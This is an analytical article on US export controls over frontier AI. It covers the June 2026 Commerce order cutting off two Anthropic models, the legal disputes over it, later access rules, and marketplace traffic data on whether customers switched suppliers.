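# Restricting exports of frontier AI: whether allies would switch suppliers, and the game-theoretic case for withholding access

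## What is being restricted, and the two arguments about it

Export restrictions on frontier AI stop foreigners from using AI models at or near the highest capability available, or from obtaining the chips and files needed to build or run them. American companies make most of these models. Governments have long controlled exports of weapons and of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In June 2026 the United States used those controls to cut off a running AI service for the first time, when the Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to deny access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries.

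Here, withholding means a decision by a government or company to deny foreigners a model it could supply. People disagree about whether a leading country gains or loses by withholding models from its allies, partly because they lump together restrictions that work quite differently.

### What a government can restrict

Chips are the oldest target. They are physical goods, so an order can stop the next delivery, but chips already installed abroad keep running. A chip control therefore takes effect over months and years, as the buyer's machines fall behind. Foreign companies can also rent chips in someone else's data centre, and US rules left that route largely open until late 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, now requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that will supply significant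 computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has been in force since November 19.

Model weights are the billions of numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the file of weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. A ban on sending weights abroad has to come before the first copy leaves, since nobody can recall a copied file, and it is useless against an open-weight model, whose developer has already put the file up for download. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a ban would also miss most foreign users of closed models, because they use the model over the internet and its weights never leave the developer's servers.

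An export control on a frontier model would apply to the developer's foreign staff. US law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export, and AI companies employ many foreigners. Rozenshtein warns that such a control might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government, and in the long run would make it hard for American companies to hire the people their lead depends on.

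That leaves hosted access, where customers use a model that runs on the supplier's servers. Nearly all foreign customers of closed American models buy this kind of access. It is also the easiest thing to switch off, because the supplier only has to stop answering requests, and every product built on the model then fails immediately.

Hosted access is also the hardest to restrict by nationality. Blocking a country is routine, because an internet address gives a fair idea of where a user is. But the June order covered anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so it applied to a German on a work visa in Boston but not to an American in Berlin. A supplier sees an account, a payment card and an internet address, none of which establishes citizenship or immigration status. One business account may also serve thousands of employees, or a product whose users the supplier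 never deals with. Anthropic said that it could not block only foreign persons at short notice, and it turned both models off for everybody, including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig told its clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that developers and their customers now have to consider whether they need internal checks on the nationality of AI users. With such checks in place, a government could aim a later order at foreigners without cutting off its own citizens.

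### Licences, deemed exports and an open legal question

An export licence is the government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. How strict a licence requirement is depends on how officials treat applications. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China from a "presumption of denial", where officials refuse by default, to case-by-case review, though sellers still needed a licence.

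US export law covers more than shipments. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's country of most recent citizenship or permanent residency. For example, showing controlled blueprints to an Indian engineer in a Texas laboratory counts as an export to India.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company through a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a regulation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly against semiconductor sales to China, often before issuing broader public rules. The June order took this form. It rested on two provisions, which the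 law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on diversion to military-intelligence users in a few countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Commerce used this regulation to cover every foreigner in the world, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

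The harder question is whether there was any export to license. A user in Paris types a prompt, and a server in the United States runs the model and sends back text. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay written soon after the order, makes the fullest case that nothing has been exported. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that neither briefly seeing an item nor merely having potential access to it is necessarily a release. The user of a hosted model never sees its weights, architecture or source code. BIS advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown notes are still on the bureau's website, also hold that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under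 export control, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

In the government's favour, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless writes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the sort of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Commerce could add that access leads to release through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. The Harvard Law Review essay answers that programmers can, with effort, work back from the machine-readable form of a program ("object code") to its source code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, laborious extraction from a model should not count as release. Distillation may work better than this comparison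 suggests, but it takes a massive number of queries, so it would seem to justify limits on volume or on suspicious accounts more readily than a ban that stops a Canadian lawyer from using a model to summarise contracts.

Rozenshtein offers a theory that does not rely on the word "release". The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and working attack software that a model writes on request might qualify. The user clearly receives the output, so something is transferred. This seems to be the government's strongest argument, though it covers only some outputs. To justify a ban on all foreign use on this theory, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous outputs, and the two sides disagreed about that. The letter also named the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their outputs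 would help someone build.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Commerce later withdrew the controls, including those on deemed exports. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reproduces a statement in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the withdrawal on a new evaluation of the risk of diversion. He conceded nothing about the law, and Commerce could claim the same authority again. The legal doubt is little help to a foreign customer, because Anthropic complied within hours and the lawsuit came eleven days later.

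### How US policy swung

The first American attempt to control models was the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It required a licence, worldwide, for exports of advanced chips and of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Open-weight models were exempt. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, among them Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy with few limits. China, Russia and other states under US arms embargoes were shut out. All other countries faced caps on chips, including some US allies in NATO and the European Union, such as Poland and Portugal.

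Companies had until mid-May 2025 to comply. On May 13, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". The announcement did not itself repeal the rule. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the announcement, and the law firm Pillsbury concluded from its decision that the rule was still legally in effect. So when Commerce cut off Fable and Mythos in June 2026, a control on closed weights was still in effect, though unenforced. It would have been of little use for cutting off the models, since it covered their weights and not their answers. BIS formally rescinded the earlier rule in the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips.

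Meanwhile the administration was promoting exports. Under an executive order from President Trump, the Commerce Department set up an American AI Exports Program, through which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a "full stack" package of hardware, data, models, security and applications. In the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), issued in March, the under secretary for international trade said the United States can stay ahead in AI only if it can sell the technology to its allies. Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November Commerce picked the first 33 groups. By then the programme had become the American SI Exports Program, because US agencies now write "Super Intelligence" instead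 of "Artificial Intelligence". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that chosen packages get priority in talks between governments, faster export-control reviews and referrals for federal financing. Also in November, Commerce agreed to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

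Some who favour exporting doubt that the programme does much. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to run it as economic statecraft rather than as a way to approve deals that industry would have made anyway. Their article appeared on June 11, the day before the order to Anthropic. That month, the same department was both inviting allies to build on American AI and showing them how quickly it could withdraw part of it.

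### The suppliers open to an ally

An ally has roughly four sources of capable AI. Closed American models, chiefly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the strongest, and customers use them as a hosted service. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have released strong open-weight models, which a foreign company can download and run on its own machines, and no government can then switch off that copy. The French company Mistral sells hosted models and publishes the weights of others. The fourth source is national projects, such as Apertus, which Swiss public institutions released in 2025, and the models South Korea's government is paying domestic companies to develop.

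Countries that run AI models domestically still depend on the US government, because most of the chips are designed by American companies. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the buyer is owned by an American company. A Brazilian firm that replaces a hosted American model with its own machines may therefore still need a US licence, for the chips instead of the model.

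### The two arguments

The argument against withholding access from allies is that it speeds the growth of rival suppliers, which the United States should want to keep small. A company or ministry that builds its work on a hosted model is harmed when it loses access, and after one cutoff it will expect another. It therefore moves to a supplier outside Washington's control, as do others who saw the cutoff. American developers lose revenue that would have paid for research, while Chinese or European competitors gain users, income and experience. Engineers learn the competitors' tools and build on them, which makes the move hard to reverse. The United States also loses influence, because threatening to cut off access works only on customers who still depend on it.

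The argument for withholding access starts from the size of the lead. If the leader's models are far better than any others, few customers will leave for good, and those who do will be using something worse. Access, meanwhile, helps followers catch up, because they can distil the model, use it in their own research, or put it to economic and military use. If AI also begins to do the research that produces better AI (recursive self-improvement), a lead of some months could grow into a much larger one, and the leader would have reason to care more about its relative position than about this year's sales. Followers with access to the best models could run the same process. On this view, withholding access is worth the loss of customers, which may be temporary because they would come back for a much better product.

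These arguments do not directly contradict each other. Allies might switch suppliers in large numbers and the leader might still come out ahead, or they might reluctantly stay while the leader gains nothing from restricting their access.

### Being cut off, and fearing it

How customers respond after losing access is a separate question from how they respond to the risk of losing it. People often treat evidence about one as evidence about both.

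A customer whose model has been switched off can only move to another model or wait. Moving use from a restricted model to another is called substitution. It happens within hours or days and shows up in usage figures, and much of it may reverse when access returns.

Fear of a cutoff changes customers' behavior more slowly than an actual cutoff does, but it can do so even if no cutoff happens. The effect depends on the cutoff risk, meaning the probability the customer assigns to access being withdrawn. A customer who thinks the risk is real may hedge by keeping a working alternative ready while still using the leading supplier every day. Hedging barely shows in usage figures. It shows in contracts with a second supplier, software written so that models can be exchanged, and public money for national models, and it can outlast the restriction that prompted it. So users returning after a short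 interruption does not prove that the interruption did the supplier no harm, and a minister's speech about technological sovereignty does not show that anyone has changed models.

Customers who do move have four destinations, and the consequences for the leading country differ a great deal:

- Another model from the same country. The June order named two models from one company, so a customer could go to another American developer. The revenue stays in the United States, but the customer is as exposed as before to the next order from Washington.
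- A model from a third country, such as one of Mistral's. The leader loses the business, though not to its main rival.
- A model from a rival, which for the United States means China. This is the outcome that opponents of withholding fear most.
- A model built at home, which gives the customer the most control and usually costs the most for the capability it gets.

Real cases can fit more than one of these categories. A national project may start from Chinese open weights and train them further on local data, and its sponsors will call the result home-built. A customer that sends routine work to a cheap open-weight model and keeps the hard tasks on an American one has switched for part of its work and hedged for the rest.

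## The June 2026 cutoff and the access rules that followed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was generally available and had strong safeguards against cyberattack work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The Commerce Department issued its order on June 12, and by that night no customer anywhere could use either model.

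### The order of June 12

Officials first tried to get the models withdrawn without an order. One told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that they had talked to Anthropic for hours early that Friday without success. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., Washington time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and would not describe the threat. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. In Axios' timeline, the government set the 90-minute deadline during the phone call, and it expired almost three hours before the letter arrived. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, instead describes the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the letter.

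Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for an individually validated licence before any export, re-export or transfer, including deemed exports. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could formally have asked for permission, but an export licence covers a particular recipient, and the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Its own foreign researchers needed licences too. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

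Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available to both foreigners and Americans throughout. Customers who lost Fable 5 on Friday night could go back to the Anthropic model they had been using on Monday.

### The government's case and Anthropic's answer

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The next day, David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's version on X. He said officials passed on the warning and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused either to fix the flaw or to pull the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). The officials' grievance was evidently partly about how Anthropic had behaved on the phone.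 A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours" (quoted in IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem (quoted in Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

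In the letter itself, Lutnick instead cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, according to the Reuters report in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. This reason fits the legal provision he was using, but it does not follow from the Amazon report. American criminals could also exploit a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, so the flaw does not by itself explain a ban based on nationality.

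Other reported motives would explain it better. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials worried a Chinese organisation had already got into Mythos, though which organisation, and how, remained unclear. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, mentions a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. This is the only explanation in which an ally's access was itself the offence, and the Council reports it as one claim in a heated debate. Officials may also have chosen export control because they wanted the models down that day and it was the power they could use within an afternoon.

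Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and minor. The company said on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence. It added that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a "universal" jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. It argued that if a narrow bypass justified recalling a model, no leading developer could release anything. After two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could match what Fable 5 had produced in the Amazon report.

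If that is right, foreigners cut off by the order could still get from a Chinese company anything this flaw would have given them. The tests are Anthropic's own, and the government does not appear to have published its evidence, so outsiders cannot compare the two. Still, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic within two days. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, both before and after the company improved them.

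In an essay earlier that month, Rozenshtein recalls, Amodei had argued that a government should be able to stop a release, provided that outside assessors judged the risk and the law guarded against arbitrary or political use. Anthropic objected to the lack of any such process, not to the power itself.

The company also had reason to suspect that the government held a grudge against it. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put it on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. A foreign customer would want to know whether the company was right. Moving to OpenAI would be enough protection if the order came from a feud with one company,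 but not if it came from a policy on powerful models, since any American supplier could then face the same restrictions.

### How access came back

On June 18, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office, they asked what facts supported the finding of a military-intelligence risk, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, who would decide whether to restore access, and whether other developers should expect such letters. They requested answers by June 26, but Commerce does not appear to have published any.

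Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for litigators, sued on June 23. It asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order and said it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export control and emergency powers statutes and had broken the law on administrative procedure, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also called Fable 5 "integral" to its platform, though the model had been on sale for only three days before the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week after the filing, which left a judge little to decide. No ruling seems to have followed, and the legality of the June letter remains untested.

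Almost daily talks between Anthropic's technical staff and officials led to a second letter from Lutnick on June 26. It exempted Mythos 5 from the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list held roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, and Anthropic described them as US organisations. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable. For four days, access to Mythos 5 depended on a person's employer rather than nationality, so an American at an unlisted firm could not use it even though an Indian engineer at a listed American firm could.

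On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new automated filter that blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases. The filter also stops ordinary users' harmless coding requests more often, and the system then hands those requests to the older Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also published four commitments to the US government:

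- early access, before broad release, to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
- quick notice of significant jailbreaks and misuse, and threat reports ahead of publication;
- staff and computing power for joint safety research;
- work towards a shared, voluntary testing standard for the industry.

Anthropic presents these four commitments as partly existing practice and partly its own proposals. But it negotiated while the controls were in force, and in his June 26 letter Lutnick had already noted its promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". A customer could reasonably see the commitments as a condition of the models' return. All four are to the US government, and none gives foreign customers a notice period before another shutdown or any assurance that there won't be one.

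Foreign users' access to Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model, was less certain than their access to Fable 5. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but it was still coordinating with the government on extending Mythos 5 to the rest of its Glasswing partners, including international ones. Access to both models was restored, according to a one-line update on July 1, which did not list who had Mythos 5.

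### What an 18-day cutoff can test

The June order was a mild test of whether customers leave. It lasted 18 days, and Rozenshtein noted within the first three that both sides wanted a quick settlement. A customer who expects access back within weeks has little reason to switch suppliers. The models were also so new that few firms can have rebuilt products around them in three days, and Opus 4.8 was still available. Many departures over so small a loss would be strong evidence that customers switch, but if most stayed, that would reveal little about how they would react to losing a model they had relied on for years.

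American customers lost the same service on the same evening, but only foreigners learned that Washington would exclude them by nationality. If foreign customers afterwards moved away from American suppliers more than American customers did, the difference would suggest how much of the shift came from fear of another order rather than from the outage. The estimate would be very rough because the two groups differ in other ways, such as how much they used Chinese models beforehand.

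The June cutoff provides almost no test of the argument for withholding access. That argument predicts that the leading country gains when its own companies and researchers keep a tool that others lack, but in June American companies lost the tool too. Eighteen days would also have been too short for an advantage to build up. The cutoff provides no evidence on whether withholding access works as a threat, because officials did not target allies and, as far as public accounts show, did not ask them for anything in exchange for access. Allied customers lost access because Lutnick's wording made no exception for them.

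Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the June cutoff caused a loss of trust among users worldwide that will be hard to repair, even though the cutoff was reversed. They may be right, but they published on July 1, the day Fable 5 returned, which was too early to observe how long the distrust would last.

### GPT-5.6 and approval before launch

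While Fable 5 was still off, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI called the step temporary and said it did not want government-controlled access to become the norm. It did not name the companies, so outsiders could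 not tell whether any were foreign.

The limits ended on July 9, after testing by CAISI. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). A White House official rejected the phrase, saying no permission was required and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

A request like this carries much less legal force than the June order, but it is harder to contest. Legion could ask a court to strike down a letter, while OpenAI's customers had no order to challenge. A request also harms customers less. Nobody had yet built a product on GPT-5.6 that could break, and most customers only had to wait 13 days for a better model. A government that withholds access by delaying launches should therefore drive away fewer customers than one that switches services off, and it may be tempted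 to withhold access more often.

The request also weakened the view that the June order was only a quarrel with Anthropic. Between June 26 and June 30, most foreign customers could not get the newest model from either Anthropic or OpenAI. Those who had switched to OpenAI after losing Fable 5 would have been using GPT-5.5.

In mid-July CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the practice was becoming general. Two people familiar with the matter said the administration had begun to decide which companies and other organisations could use the latest models. Until then, Anthropic had chosen its own early users through Glasswing, and OpenAI had done the same through a similar programme called Daybreak. A White House official again denied that the government approves releases.

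### A framework outsiders cannot read

The administration's formal policy is an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order allows developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a new model before release, so officials can check for advanced cyber capabilities and other security concerns. It expressly creates no mandatory licensing or pre-clearance, as the law firm HSF Kramer notes in *License to model* (2026).

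Agencies finished the detailed framework by the August 1 deadline. The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Only participating companies learn the details. The framework gives "trusted partners" early access to advanced models, but it was unclear whether any foreign government could be one, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that it was unknown whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

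Whether this amounts to licensing is disputed. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that it does, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic and will treat a request as a command. OpenAI's conduct two weeks after the order fits this argument, though OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay anyway. The White House is correct that no law requires a company to wait for approval, but a company that refuses now knows that Commerce can respond with a letter that takes effect the same day.

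An open licensing system might be easier for foreign customers to deal with. An article in War on the Rocks calls for the kind of standing body that the executive order disclaims, because each unpredictable pause in American access, it argues, pushes developers and governments towards Chinese models. Published rules could be stricter than the present practice and still lower the cutoff risk, because a bank in Frankfurt, for example, could find out in advance which models it might lose and why.

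No such rules had appeared by early December 2026. The November rule on remote access concerns chips. It also ended the unenforced control on closed weights, so the United States formally controls models less than it did in June. The power that Lutnick used remains in place. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told The Information that export controls can keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

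## What users did when access was cut

Nobody has published a count of the customers that American AI companies lost because of the June order. The closest available evidence is traffic on model marketplaces, where developers can use many companies' models through one account and switch between them by editing a line or two of code. If a cutoff sends users elsewhere within days, the shift should appear first in this traffic.

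Most of the published figures come from one marketplace, OpenRouter. It publishes each model's total usage in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

### OpenRouter traffic in June 2026

The most detailed attempt to use these records is an independent study posted soon after Fable 5 came back, *Quantitative Analysis*. It takes daily traffic for 446 models, groups the models by developer and compares four weeks: the week before Fable 5's launch, launch week, and two weeks of the cutoff. It concludes that Anthropic lost users and that they went mainly to GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. These are its figures, as percentages of tokens:

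| Developer | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 | Change from first week | Change from launch week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 17.6 | −1.5 | −3.1 |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 6.7 | +6.7 | +6.7 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9 | 24.5 | 25.3 | 22.1 | −6.8 | −2.4 |
| OpenAI | 3.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4.5 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| Google | 10.5 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 7.3 | −3.2 | −1.4 |
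| Xiaomi | 12.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 15.1 | +2.8 | +0.8 |
| MiniMax | 12.0 | 15.6 | 11.6 | 11.3 | −0.7 | −4.3 |
| Tencent | 13.6 | 13.2 | 11.3 | 10.6 | −3.0 | −2.6 |

The study puts Anthropic's loss at 3.1 percentage points, measured from launch week. That week is a poor starting point because Fable 5 was on sale for less than four days of it, while developers were trying out a new model, and was cut off for the rest. Measured from the week before the launch, the loss is 1.5 points.

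Anthropic's traffic also grew in absolute terms over the same four weeks. According to the study, OpenRouter's total rose from about 24 trillion tokens in the first week to 32 trillion in the last, so Anthropic's rose from roughly 4.6 trillion to 5.6 trillion. The study reports a decline, from 5.95 trillion to 5.63 trillion, because it starts counting in launch week.

The table's other rows are a bigger problem for the study's conclusion. Nobody restricted DeepSeek, Google or Tencent in June, yet all three lost more share than Anthropic between the first week and the last. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, lost more than Anthropic after launch week. A popular new model lowers other developers' shares whether or not a government has restricted them. If the cutoff had driven many users away from Anthropic, it should have lost more share over the four weeks than competitors that stayed available,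 but it didn't.

OpenAI gained about a point, as one would expect if some Anthropic users moved to another American model. A gain this small could easily have another cause.

### Checking the study against OpenRouter's totals

The study dates Fable 5's return to July 3 instead of July 1, and it says GLM-5.2's release on June 16 came "exactly one day" after the cutoff, when it came four days after. These mistakes do not affect the traffic figures, but two other errors do.

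The table's zero for GLM in early June appears to count GLM-5.2 alone. The previous version, GLM-5.1, processed about 63 billion tokens a day before the cutoff, according to the study's daily figures, which is nearly 2% of the weekly total. With both versions included, GLM's share rose from about 2% to a little over 7%, and it did not grow between the third week and the fourth.

The other error is in the total. Hwang, a reporter for the Korean outlet DigitalToday, cites OpenRouter figures of 44.6 trillion tokens for the week before launch and 47.1 trillion for launch week. In *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑，美国份额一年内从72%跌至33%*, 宋 (2026), a reporter at China's National Business Daily, used the same source to calculate 46.7 trillion for June 22–28, about the same as the week before. The study therefore seems to have captured little more than half of the traffic in its first week and over two-thirds in its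 last. Most of the market growth it found probably came from this increase in coverage.

The study counts only the text that users send to models, while OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) also include the models' replies. This difference cannot explain a gap of 15 trillion tokens, because input makes up nearly all of the traffic from software agents, which reread long files at every step.

Using OpenRouter's totals changes the result. GLM-5.2's 2.11 trillion tokens in the week of June 22 were about 4.5% of the marketplace, compared with 6.7% in the study. If the study captured all of Anthropic's traffic, Anthropic's share went from about 10% before launch to nearly 13% in launch week and about 12% two weeks later. The cutoff would then have reduced Anthropic's share by roughly half a point from its peak, leaving it above its pre-launch level. This estimate combines two datasets and could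 be off by a point or more, which is about the size of the effect in dispute.

The National Business Daily reported that American models' tokens fell 26% in a single week of the cutoff, but this probably overstates the drop in their use. The newspaper added up only the models on OpenRouter's weekly leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had just dropped off it, so the American total lost all of that model's tokens, though people were presumably still using it.

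### The arrival of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 during the cutoff, making it available to developers through an online service on June 16 and publishing the weights the next day. It was the strongest open-weight model at the time and came second only to Claude Opus 4.8 on three long coding tests, according to *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*. It cost about a fifth as much as Opus 4.8. With that performance and price, it would have gained users even without the cutoff.

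From June 13 to 15, Fable 5 was gone and GLM-5.2 had not yet arrived. GLM traffic on those days was 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens, below its earlier daily average. It rose to 262 billion on June 16 and 600 billion on June 17, then settled at around 330 billion. The rise began on the day GLM-5.2 appeared, but the lull before it does not prove that the cutoff had no effect, because two of the three days fell on a weekend and the ageing GLM-5.1 was no substitute for Fable 5.

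GLM-5.1 accounted for much of that first surge. Its traffic jumped to 345 billion tokens on June 17 and fell to 67 billion two days later, as GLM-5.2 took over. The study suggests that automatic routing in coding tools or developers trying one version and then the other may have caused this. In either case, much of the peak was not a lasting change of supplier.

Strong Chinese releases have caused jumps like this before. According to figures the study itself cites from RAND, an American research institute, Chinese models went from 3% to 13% of the world market within two months of the release of DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, when no American model had been withdrawn. RAND measured a different market, so the sizes of the two jumps are not comparable, but a good and cheap model was evidently enough to cause one.

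The cutoff may still have helped Z.ai. It removed the one widely available model that was clearly better, and Z.ai took advantage of its absence. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the company told customers frontier intelligence should not be something a few rules could withdraw at any moment. Its shares rose more than 30% in a day. Investors clearly expected the order to bring Z.ai business, though the share price also reflected how good its own model was.

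Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) provides a partial check, covering traffic from applications that use its gateway, a service much like OpenRouter. GLM-5.2's daily tokens there grew about fiftyfold between June 16 and the end of the month, and it ranked eleventh in the last week. The number of customers using it grew much faster than the number of tokens, so many were sending it only a little work. Companies might do this to test a fallback in case of another cutoff, or simply out of curiosity about a new model.

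Vercel's data also show that customers had little to lose when access to Fable 5 was cut. In the four days it was available, Fable 5 reached 22 requests for every 100 that customers sent to Opus 4.8. That was quick adoption for a new model, but most of Anthropic's customers were still doing most of their work on Opus 4.8, which remained available.

### Tokens and money

Token counts exaggerate the importance of cheap models. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, while GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro about $0.87 (Fortune, 2026). A customer who moves a large, simple task to DeepSeek shifts many tokens but very little revenue.

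On Vercel's gateway in June, the open-weight developers had 29% of tokens but under 4% of spending, while four American developers received 95% of spending. Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65% in May to 61%, and OpenAI's rose from 13.3% to 16.1%. If the cutoff moved any money on Vercel, most of it seems to have stayed with American developers. However, the figures are monthly, so they combine the days before and after June 12, and Anthropic's share was also roughly 61% in April.

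TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reports that Anthropic's share of Vercel spending recovered to 65.1% in July. Its share had fallen in June, when it lost its best model, but total spending on the gateway grew 27% that month, so spending on Anthropic's models still rose by nearly a fifth.

Company revenue supports the same conclusion. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, quotes Financial Times figures that put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. That rules out a mass departure, but a smaller one among foreign customers is still quite possible, since the figures cover the whole world and demand for AI was growing very fast.

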